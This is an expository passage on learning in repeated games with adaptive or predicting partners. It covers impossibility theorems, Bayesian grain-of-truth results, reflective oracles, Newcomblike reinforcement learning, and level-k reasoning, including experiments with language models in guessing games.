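The construction depends on whether the algorithm ever stops exploring. If it always eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. With ten actions, each earns about 0.1 a round during this period, so the agent has no basis for preferring any of them, and there must be at least one that it had at most a 10% chance of settling on. From then on, the partner plays that action whenever the agent played it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. An agent that has settled on any other action keeps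 earning about 0.1 a round and never discovers that it could earn 1. The algorithm's expected shortfall is about 0.8 a round.

If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner plays at random each time the agent switches to a new action, and starts to match the action only after the agent has kept to it for longer than was likely. The partner can calculate this wait because it knows the algorithm. It sets each wait so that the agent's chance of outlasting it is half the chance for the previous wait, and these chances add up to less than δ over the whole game. The agent therefore almost certainly sees only random play and earns 0.1 a round, even though any of the ten actions would have earned 1 if the agent had kept to it. Longer trials don't help, because the partner lengthens the waits too.

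An algorithm can also decide at random whether it will ever settle. Loftin and Oliehoek pair such an algorithm with whichever of the two partners does more damage, which is why the general bound is lower than 0.8.

The theorem also holds under a different measure, which Loftin and Oliehoek call open-ended regret. It compares the agent's payoff with what the best candidate could still earn after the worst possible history. By this measure, an agent that sets off a grim trigger in the three-column game and then earns 1 a round has no regret, because the worst history would also have left it with 1. But the partners in the proof do no lasting damage, so the two measures agree against them.

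The theorem describes a rather strange worst case. The partner has to know the agent's algorithm in detail. If both agents receive the same payoffs, as the story of two partners with a common goal suggests, the partner also hurts itself by making the agent wait. And if the algorithm might never settle, perhaps no computer program can calculate the waiting times. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program can learn to do well against every open-ended partner that is itself a program. Their result rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect failure against partners who are not trying to thwart the agent.

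### Environments that allow recovery

Stronger assumptions make learning possible. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) give the agent a list of possible environments that may contain other agents. The true environment must be on the list, which can be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered.

An environment is recoverable if, after any finite series of actions, some strategy can still bring the average payoff back to its best level again and again. If every environment on a list of possible environments is recoverable, a single strategy can repeatedly get as close as desired to the best average payoff in whichever one is real. Its average may drop between those times.

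To keep the average up, the agent must also be able to recover quickly. Suppose one agent takes k wrong actions and then learns the truth, while another has acted optimally from the start. Ryabko and Hutter call the environment value-stable if, from then on, the first agent falls further behind only by an amount that grows more slowly than k. If this loss is √k, for example, the agent loses 100 after 10,000 wrong actions and 1,000 after a million. A partner using fictitious play in the game with A and B is recoverable but not value-stable. After k rounds of B, the agent needs about k/2 rounds of A before it starts to earn 2 per round. It earns 2 less than the optimal agent in each of those rounds, so the loss is about k.

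For value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove that one strategy can reach the best long-run average in every environment on the list. If nothing is random, the agent starts with the first environment that fits its history and acts optimally for it until its average payoff is close to the predicted value. Then it acts as if it were in the next environment where the predicted payoff is higher. If it doesn't get that payoff, it rules that environment out. If it does, it returns to its first hypothesis and tests both again with a smaller margin of error, until its history contradicts one of them. Since only finitely many environments come before the true one, the agent eventually reaches it. When payoffs are random, the agent uses a statistical test instead of a contradiction to rule out environments.

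This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because Ryabko and Hutter construct a strategy for a list that is already fixed, whereas Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner to defeat an algorithm that is already fixed. If that algorithm is one of Ryabko and Hutter's, the partner must either be missing from the list or fail to be value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter's theorem also concerns only the limit, so it gives no bound on how long the search will take.

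Poland and Hutter give a rate for Follow or Explore, an algorithm similar to the strategic experts algorithm but with trials that lengthen much more slowly. After T rounds, the agent's average payoff approaches that of the best candidate, judged in the situations the agent has brought about, at a rate of T^(−1/10), so halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many rounds. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, the method can handle a partner that takes longer to judge as the game goes on, provided that time grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds, the fourth root is 10, but a partner using fictitious play may need 10,000 rounds to respond.

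Poland and Hutter tested a faster version of the algorithm in a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5. One of the partners, "three tit for tat", defects at first and cooperates only after the agent has cooperated three times in a row. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating therefore earns 0 for three rounds and then 3 a round, so a trial of cooperation must last at least five rounds to average more than the 1 a round that the agent gets by defecting. Trials become that long after about 800 trials in the faster version, compared with about 390,000 under the schedule used in the proof.

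The agent learned to cooperate with this partner within 20,000 rounds. A Bayesian planner learned to cooperate with ordinary tit for tat much sooner, but never with three tit for tat, because it planned too few rounds ahead for the attempt to appear worthwhile. Two agents that both used Follow or Explore usually ended up defecting, but in a stag hunt they learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs.

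### Assuming that partners are rational

Much of the work since 2022, including Arora's, limits how the other agent can react. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* proves that no algorithm can learn efficiently against an opponent that has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. A short memory and a fixed way of reacting are still not enough if the agent has exponentially many strategies to try, so the paper's positive results also assume that the opponent reacts similarly to similar strategies.

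Loftin and Oliehoek instead propose restricting the partner's reasons for adapting. In one version, the partner chooses the simplest program among its best responses to what it believes about the agent. If it is sure the agent will play 1 in the three-column game, it will play 1, because a grim trigger would make its program more complicated without earning it anything. If it thinks the agent is equally likely to stick to either action, adapting is worth the extra complexity. Another version limits the number of steps in the agents' reasoning about each other. The 2022 paper does not provide a learning algorithm for either version.

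*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a group of partners who are rational in another sense. Each member keeps its regret low against anyone. When two members meet, they do about as well as they would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. A member can achieve this by following the group's convention and switching to a rule such as multiplicative weights if its regret gets too high.

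This kind of rationality still does not protect a newcomer from early mistakes. Members of the group could start every game with a secret sequence of moves and fall back on ordinary learning if the other agent gets one move wrong. This is the matching-pennies trap again, except that the partner now has a reason for it, since it can use the sequence to identify agents that can be trusted to know the convention.

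Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* that a newcomer to a group cannot rely on cooperation without prior information. They then let the newcomer watch members of the group play each other before it joins. In their hardest case, an opening of five moves with two actions per agent can go in 1,024 ways. If the newcomer has seen half of these openings, the group fails to recognise it in 48% of its games. It must have seen about 970 to bring the failure rate below 5%.

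But it only needs to copy the group's opening for long enough to establish normal play. It can then commit to a randomly chosen mixture of actions. It picks the mixture so that the partner's best response earns the partner, on average, about as much as before. A partner with low regret must do nearly that well, whatever it does.

This greatly reduces the amount of observation needed, but the requirement is still large. Suppose there are two actions and four types of agent with different payoffs, and the newcomer imitates for five rounds. To keep the part of the error due to imperfect imitation below 0.1, the bound requires about 74 million observed games. For 100 rounds, it requires a 69-digit number of games. Fewer games may be enough, since the bound gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one.

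The guarantee also covers the partner's payoff, not the newcomer's, although Loftin and colleagues expect the two to go together in practice. It sets a low standard in games where interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only one-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so two members of such a group can defect in every round and still count as cooperating successfully.

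## Predicting agents who are predicting you

Ryabko and Hutter's agent works through a list of possible environments until it finds one that fits. A Bayesian agent considers the whole list at once. It gives a prior probability to every strategy the others might be using, shifts probability towards the strategies that predict their actions well, and plays a best response to the resulting forecast. Economists call this rational learning. It can handle adaptive agents, because a strategy on the list may react to anything in the history. But the other agent may be learning in the same way, in which case its strategy depends on what it expects the first agent to do.

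### A budget for mistakes

Let w(s | h) be the probability that the agent gives to strategy s after history h, and s(b | h) the probability that s then plays b. The agent's forecast is

$$\xi(b\mid h)=\sum_s w(s\mid h)\,s(b\mid h),$$

and once it has seen the other agent play b, it updates each weight by

$$w(s\mid h,b)=w(s\mid h)\,\frac{s(b\mid h)}{\xi(b\mid h)}.$$

Suppose an agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma assigns 99% probability to facing the coin-tosser and 1% to facing tit-for-tat, but the other agent is in fact playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat's next action is always certain, and the coin-tosser takes that same action half the time, so each round doubles the odds that the other agent is playing tit-for-tat, whatever the first agent does. The probability of tit-for-tat rises to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If the agent had to choose one action permanently after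 seven rounds, it would choose to cooperate, because it would expect a long-run average payoff of about 2.3 per round from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the general bound. If μ is the true strategy and w(μ) its prior weight, then over any number of rounds n

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\xi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

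KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. When the true action is certain, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave that action. The bound holds because the forecast is a weighted average that includes the true distribution, so it gives any sequence of actions at least w(μ) times its true probability.

A prior weight of 0.01 on the truth limits the total error to 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the example, the agent's error is 0.68 nats in the first round and 4.5 over the first ten. In the whole game, the agent could give a probability of only 50% to an action that was certain to happen in at most six rounds. A weight of one in a million raises the limit only to 13.8 nats, so a poor prior does not do much harm as long as it doesn't rule out the truth.

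### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. In its simplest form, the agent's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The agent's forecasts of the entire future also converge to the true probabilities under a weaker condition, which is that its prior gives positive probability to every event that has a positive true probability. This includes events that depend on infinitely many rounds, such as a certain long-run frequency of cooperation.

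Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which agents know their own payoffs, see all actions and discount future payoffs. It assumes that each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others, and that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is a round after which play is within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

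An agent can correctly forecast what happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, and an agent is 80% sure that the other plays grim trigger and 20% sure that it always cooperates. The agent expects a total of 30 from cooperating and 21.2 from defecting, so it cooperates forever. The other agent then cooperates under either hypothesis, so the first agent's beliefs never change. If the other agent does always cooperate, the first could have earned an average of 50 by defecting.

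Kalai and Lehrer call the outcome a subjective equilibrium when every agent best-responds to its beliefs and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs. In a repeated game with known payoffs and visible actions, an ordinary Nash equilibrium can always produce the same play as a subjective equilibrium. Here, two agents using grim trigger would produce it. This no longer holds when agents must also learn the payoffs of their actions, because an agent may believe that changing its actions would be disastrous and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs.

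The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the agents will reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a similar convergence result doesn't imply cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

### A list that must contain its own best response

The theorem assumes the grain of truth but does not explain where it comes from. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that has one. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the other agent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes grim trigger. A best response to any mixture of these strategies is to cooperate until the other agent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This response is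 also in the class, so two Bayesian agents whose priors include the whole class can predict each other.

If we add tit-for-tat to the class, this no longer works. An agent that has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case the other agent forgives it, but no strategy in the original class returns to cooperation.

Adding the missing best response to the list doesn't solve the problem. If the second agent adds the first agent's strategy to its list, its forecasts change, and its own best response may change too. The first agent then has to add any new best response to its own list, which changes its forecasts. Agents who reason only to a fixed depth end this loop, but each has to assume that the others stop sooner. The theorem requires a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to every reasonable prior over that class.

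### Nachbar's argument

In 1997, the economist John Nachbar showed why a rich class is hard to find. In matching pennies, for example, each agent has a list of strategies that it can learn to predict. Suppose the matcher's best response to its beliefs, s, is deterministic and is on the mismatcher's list.

If the lists are varied enough, the matcher's list contains a simple variation on s that computes what s will show next and shows the opposite. A matcher playing s against this strategy loses every round. But because the strategy is on the matcher's list, the matcher learns to predict the other agent's coin and should then win. Since s is a best response, it can't keep losing. Therefore, the mismatcher's list can't have contained s.

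Three assumptions conflict: each agent learns to predict every strategy on its list, the lists are varied enough that a strategy on one has its simple variations on the other, and each list contains the other agent's best response. Two agents who are certain that the other tosses a fair coin satisfy the first and third assumptions, because a fair coin is a best response to a fair coin, but not the second, because each list has only one entry. Lists of all computable strategies are varied, but then the best response is not computable, so it is not on the list. If it were computable, another program could run it and show the opposite side of the coin.

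The argument also applies to a best response that randomises, provided the list includes a deterministic version of it. An agent has reason to randomise only between actions it considers equally good, so breaking those ties by a fixed rule is also a best response.

### Foster and Young's unknown payoffs

The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a related result in 2001 for agents who do not know each other's payoffs. Their conclusion holds whatever is on each agent's list. A simplified version with agents who care only about the current round shows the conflict.

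Suppose the matcher earns 1 + e for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise. Chance draws e once, from the range between −0.1 and 0.1, and only the matcher learns it. The mismatcher has a similar secret number. If the matcher forecasts heads with probability q, it is indifferent only when

$$q(1+e)-(1-q)=(1-q)-q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q=\frac{2}{4+e}.$$

Suppose each agent's forecast depends only on the history of play. There are countably many finite histories, each with one forecast, while e can take any value in a continuous range. The chance that some forecast exactly equals 2/(4 + e) is therefore zero, and the same is true of the mismatcher. Both agents always have a strict preference, so neither randomises.

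The matcher and the mismatcher cannot both give more than 52% to the side the other is about to show, because then the matcher would match and the mismatcher would mismatch in the same round. So in every round at least one of them gives the other's actual choice a probability of 52% or less, which adds at least 0.65 nats to their combined prediction error. If each had given the other's strategy a prior weight of 0.01, their combined error could never exceed 9.2 nats. It would pass that limit within 15 rounds, so they cannot both have had this grain of truth.

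Four assumptions clash: agents play exact best responses, their payoffs are secret and drawn from a continuous range, they base forecasts only on observed play, and their forecasts become accurate. The conflict depends to a surprising degree on the first assumption. If e is 0.04 and both agents toss fair coins, the matcher can forecast perfectly and loses only 0.01 a round by not always showing heads. Agents willing to give up that much can predict each other.

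### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues escape Nachbar's conclusion with a device called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions which ordinary programs may be unable to answer. This one takes a program T that outputs 0 or 1, an input x and a probability p, and answers whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself consult the same oracle. The rules are

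$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Pr[T(x)=1]>p,\\ 0 & \text{if } \Pr[T(x)=0]>1-p,\\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last line prevents a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. The only permissible behavior is to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which falls under the last line.

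An agent can use the oracle to find a best response. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects V_a from one action and V_b from another. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V_a − V_b) and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The class of strategies that programs can carry out with this oracle includes all computable strategies and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class itself.

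In matching pennies, the class contains a strategy that queries the oracle about s's choice and shows the opposite. But s can now be indifferent and let the oracle choose at random, in which case the other agent also gets a random answer. The class need not contain a deterministic strategy that settles these ties in a fixed way, because the oracle doesn't reliably reveal a tie. That appears to be how the class avoids Nachbar's contradiction. Foster and Young's example remains outside the class. There are only countably many programs, so each can have a positive prior weight, but almost no number drawn from a continuous range can be calculated by a program.

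The 2016 paper focuses on agents who do not know the game. Such agents can have a grain of truth and still avoid an action forever because their prior makes the action look dangerous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all agents do this, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment.

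This did not quite settle Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian agents in a known game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. In the new solution, Bayesian agents in a known repeated game also converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. They may randomise in this equilibrium, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to.

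### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far predict everyone's actions but their own. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent's own behavior. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it observes. If one of its hypotheses is that the other agent is a copy of it, its own choice is evidence of what the other agent will choose.

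For an action a after history h, the agent forecasts the other's simultaneous action b by

$$\rho(b\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(b\mid h),$$

where λ runs over the possible universes. No universe on the list lets a influence b. The forecast still depends on a, because a changes the weights.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response given its beliefs, and its beliefs about the whole course of play, including its own actions, match the true probabilities. The ε-version still requires an exact best response but allows the beliefs to be off by up to ε. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in repeated games converge to an ε-version if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible action a nonzero probability.

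### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two exact copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know they are copies. An agent that treats its own action as evidence of what its twin does expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because its twin will have made the same choice. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the result.

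Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Here that is defection, because the agent can't influence its twin's choice and gets more by defecting whatever the twin does. Defenders of the evidential view reply that their agents end up with 3 and causal agents with 1. Causal theorists answer that a cooperator was lucky to have a cooperative twin and would have gotten 5 by defecting. The evidential side can object that a true copy would then have defected too. The two sides disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently, and the payoffs alone don't determine which side is right.

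The same difficulty arises in the mathematics. If both twins are certain to cooperate, the true probability of defection is zero, and ordinary conditional probability doesn't define what would follow from it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore start with beliefs that give defection a small probability, then let that probability shrink to zero. If all of it is on both twins defecting, a defector expects 1, and cooperation is an equilibrium. If all of it is on one twin defecting while the other cooperates, the defector expects 5 and should defect. Both sets of beliefs agree perfectly with what actually happens.

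Agents in a repeated game can start out unsure whether they are copies of each other. Suppose they care only about the current round and initially think there is a 10% chance that they are copies. If they are not, each believes the other is an unrelated agent with a 5% chance of always defecting and a 95% chance of tossing a fair coin each round. Each holds the same beliefs about its own behaviour. Copies must make the same moves, while unrelated agents might not, so every round of matching moves is evidence that they are copies.

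| Round | Chance of being copies | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.58 | 2.71 | Defect |
| 4 | 40% | 1.83 | 1.85 | Defect |
| 5 | 50% | 1.92 | 1.54 | Cooperate |

After four rounds of mutual defection, both agents cooperate, and they keep cooperating forever. If they had initially assigned a 1% probability to being copies of each other, they would have defected forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this is an argument for a prior, and an agent that starts with different beliefs makes no mistake in updating.

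An agent that never models itself can reach the same cooperation through a false belief. If it thinks its surroundings copy its actions, it will cooperate because it expects this to make the other agent cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues find that when agents are uncertain about the rules of the game, the subjective equilibria are mathematically the same for agents that model themselves and agents that don't.

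### Learners who never settle

Reinforcement learners face a related problem when others can predict how likely they are to take each action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which payoffs depend directly on the agent's strategy as well as on the action it takes. In the paper's example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it is always careful. If the car drives carefully only on randomly chosen days, they don't know which days those are and treat it the same every day.

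The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box or take that box and a visible sum of money. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the visible money. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the full box is worth 10 and the visible money 5, and the predictor expects the agent to take just the box with the agent's actual probability p of doing so. Taking the box alone pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 + 10p. Taking both therefore always looks better by 5, but the agent's average payoff is

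$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which is highest when it never takes both.

Bell and colleagues prove that if learners that estimate the value of each action, such as Q-learners, keep exploring and their estimates become accurate, they can settle only on a ratifiable strategy. A strategy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best one, given that the agent follows that strategy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable strategy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if a learner plays a twin that uses the same probabilities but randomizes independently. Defection always looks better by 1 + p, where p is now the probability of cooperating, so the learner can settle only on permanent defection.

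Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable strategy if payoffs change continuously with the agent's probabilities, but a learner may not reach it. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable strategy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can never settle on this strategy, because it learns that the city it favours is dangerous, switches, and then learns the same about the other.

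Softmax learners change more smoothly. They choose actions with higher estimates more often and gradually become more decisive. In simulations of a slightly altered Death in Damascus, they usually reached the ratifiable mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable strategy is to pick all actions equally often. When an agent gets close to this strategy, learning pushes it away, and Bell and colleagues prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle in this game.

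That game's payoffs are rather artificial. A more natural candidate is rock-paper-scissors against an agent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In simulations, learners kept moving between the three actions, and for one type of learner the swings grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the learners never settle.

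### What no program can calculate

No ordinary program can work as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one such oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers to any question that converges to the oracle's answer. The program lists all the questions in order. At stage k, it considers answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and checks them by running each program involved for k steps. It extends a table of answers that passes the check and returns to an earlier table if it gets stuck. There are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions, though the search does not have to visit them all.

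The strategies of Wyeth and colleagues' agents are only limit computable. A program can produce approximations that eventually converge on them, but it can't calculate them to a precision chosen in advance. Someone could therefore stop the program after any amount of time and still not know whether the agent's next action was the right one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this solution to the grain of truth problem purely theoretical, but suggests that it could lead to practical approaches.

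Meulemans and colleagues propose another oracle, which answers questions about the self-predicting agent's forecasts. It leaves out programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may treat them as if they had answered. This requires all agents to share one prior, consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, and plan only finitely far ahead. They prove that such an oracle exists, but the proof does not provide a method for running it.

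These agents need few observations compared with the computation they need, which has no similar limit even for a single forecast. If the other agent's strategy fits into a 1,000-bit program with a prior weight of 2^(−1000), the total forecasting error is at most 693 nats, the same error an agent would accumulate by giving only 50% probability to a certain action in each of 1,000 rounds.

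## Simplified models of other agents, and protection when they are wrong

Agents without an oracle have to limit how far they predict each other's predictions. They can assume that the others reason only a few steps ahead or behave in one of a few familiar ways. These assumptions make forecasts feasible to compute, but an agent that trusts a wrong forecast can do worse than one that made none.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

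Suppose everyone in a group simultaneously names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0, because anyone naming the highest number could always do better by going lower.

Level-k reasoning stops much earlier. A level-0 agent doesn't think about the others and names 50 on average. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and names 33. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names 22, and a level-3 agent names 15. In general, a level-k agent names 50 × (⅔)^k.

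Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 subjects in four groups play this game for a prize of 20 German marks a round. In the first round the average was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half the choices were near 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most 10% were at level 3 or deeper. About 10% of subjects chose numbers above 67, although two-thirds of the average can never be that high. The best choice was about 25, close to what level 2 subjects chose. Anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost.

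The groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In one group the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2, then 16.7. Each round gave the subjects a lower starting point, so the average could fall without deeper reasoning. When Nagel measured depth from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth, although the share of subjects taking three steps rose from 12% to 25%. She prefers a simpler explanation, in which subjects who went too far below the previous average go less far next time, and those who didn't go far enough go further. This fits 73% of the changes, including those in her sessions with a target of half the average.

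Level-k reasoning has an odd consequence. A level-3 agent is certain that everyone else is at level 2, though it must itself have passed through levels 0 and 1 to get there. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, an agent expects a mixture of all the levels below its own. If f(h) is the share of agents at level h, a level-k agent names

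$$s_k=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)\,s_h}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)}.$$

The usual choice for f is the Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ)τ^h/h!, where τ is the average level. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the version with the most empirical support. Camerer and his co-authors found that an average level of 1.5 fits data from many games.

With τ = 1.5, a level-2 agent thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so it names 27 instead of 22. Level 3 names 24, and even the deepest reasoner never goes below 22, because it allows for people who do not reason at all. The whole population would average 33.5. The average among Nagel's subjects was a little higher, and an average depth of about 1.1 would match it.

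### Language models in guessing games

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in Nagel's setting. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses averaged 2.8 and GPT-4o mini's 22.2, with the other models in between. GPT-4o mini was close to the best choice against Nagel's subjects and Llama would have lost to them, although the paper calls lower numbers more sophisticated.

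The models also adjusted to descriptions of the other players. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 25 against people with low scores on a test of cognitive reflection and 0.4 against people with high scores. However, the instructions described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as the people it faced, so the models may have been playing characters instead of forecasting what others would do.

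All five models missed an easy win in the two-player game. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can't lose. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses were between 19 and 26.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models for guesses against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. A model could behave this way just by expecting the two groups to guess differently, though Kim interprets the result as self-awareness. Telling the models that the others were "like you" lowered the average guess by only about one more point.

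People similarly distinguish between human and AI opponents. In the experiment reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the winner was the player whose number was closest to two-thirds of the average. Subjects chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Both programs had chosen 50, but the subjects who chose 0 still won, because two-thirds of the average of 0, 50 and 50 is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

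The guessing game is so well known that a language model may reproduce answers from its training data. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore altered several games in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They also made sure that agents at different levels would choose different actions, because in some games they choose the same one. If two agents must divide ten coins and a level-0 agent claims six, a level-1 agent claims the remaining four and a level-2 agent claims six again, so nobody can tell level 2 from level 0.

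In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, an agent asks for 50 to 70 points and receives them. It gets 24 more if it asked for exactly 2 less than the other agent, or 8 more if it asked for exactly 1 less. A level-0 agent asks for 70, a level-1 agent for 68, a level-2 agent for 66, and so on. When Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply the other agent reasoned, three of the four chose correctly in 83% to 93% of trials in the two-player games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in only about half, usually because it stopped one level short.

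The models did less well when they had to work out the other agent's level from 30 of its past choices, even though those choices were clear enough to identify the level reliably. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the request game, but fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and below 3% in a bargaining game. Most errors in the auction were off by only one level. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports a similar weakness in six earlier models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models built for reasoning did well when they could find the best move by analysis alone, but struggled to infer other agents' strategies and adapt to them.

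Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models revise their expectations during a game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data but rose slightly among Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested. Teo concludes that a model's level of reasoning depends on the kind of game and stays fixed during play. However, the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models do change their behaviour and defect in the last round.

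### A short list of types

An agent can list a few strategies, called "types", that another agent might be using, instead of estimating how deeply that agent reasons. It then updates its beliefs about which type it faces and chooses a best response to those beliefs, as a Bayesian learner would. The list is short enough to make these computations feasible.

Suppose an agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma thinks that the other is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to defect always, and that either type takes the wrong action by mistake 10% of the time. In the first round both agents defect. Tit-for-tat would have done so with probability 0.1 and the permanent defector with probability 0.9. The probability of tit-for-tat is now

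$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9}=0.1.$$

If the agent keeps defecting, it will learn nothing more. Tit-for-tat would copy its defections, so both types now predict the same actions.

The agent can find out which type it faces by cooperating in one round, defecting in the next, and watching how the other agent responds. Suppose ten rounds remain and nobody makes further mistakes. If the agent always defects, it earns 10 against either type. If it runs the test against a permanent defector, the other agent defects both times, and the agent keeps defecting and earns 9 in total. Tit-for-tat instead answers the cooperation with cooperation, so the agent earns 0 and then 5. The agent then cooperates for the rest of the game, earning 0 in the third round and 3 in each of the last seven, for a total of 26. If the probability of tit-for-tat is 10%, the test earns 10.7 on average,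 slightly more than always defecting.

An agent that planned only one round ahead would never run this test, because defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. A type-based agent therefore has to consider what it may learn as well as its rewards when it plans, and the amount of planning grows quickly with the number of rounds and types.

### Models inside models

Some types can have beliefs about the agent, which an interactive POMDP can represent. The computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced it in 2005. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the state of its environment and assigns a probability to each possible state. The interactive version adds the other agent's possible models to the state. A model includes the other agent's payoffs, what it can observe and what it believes.

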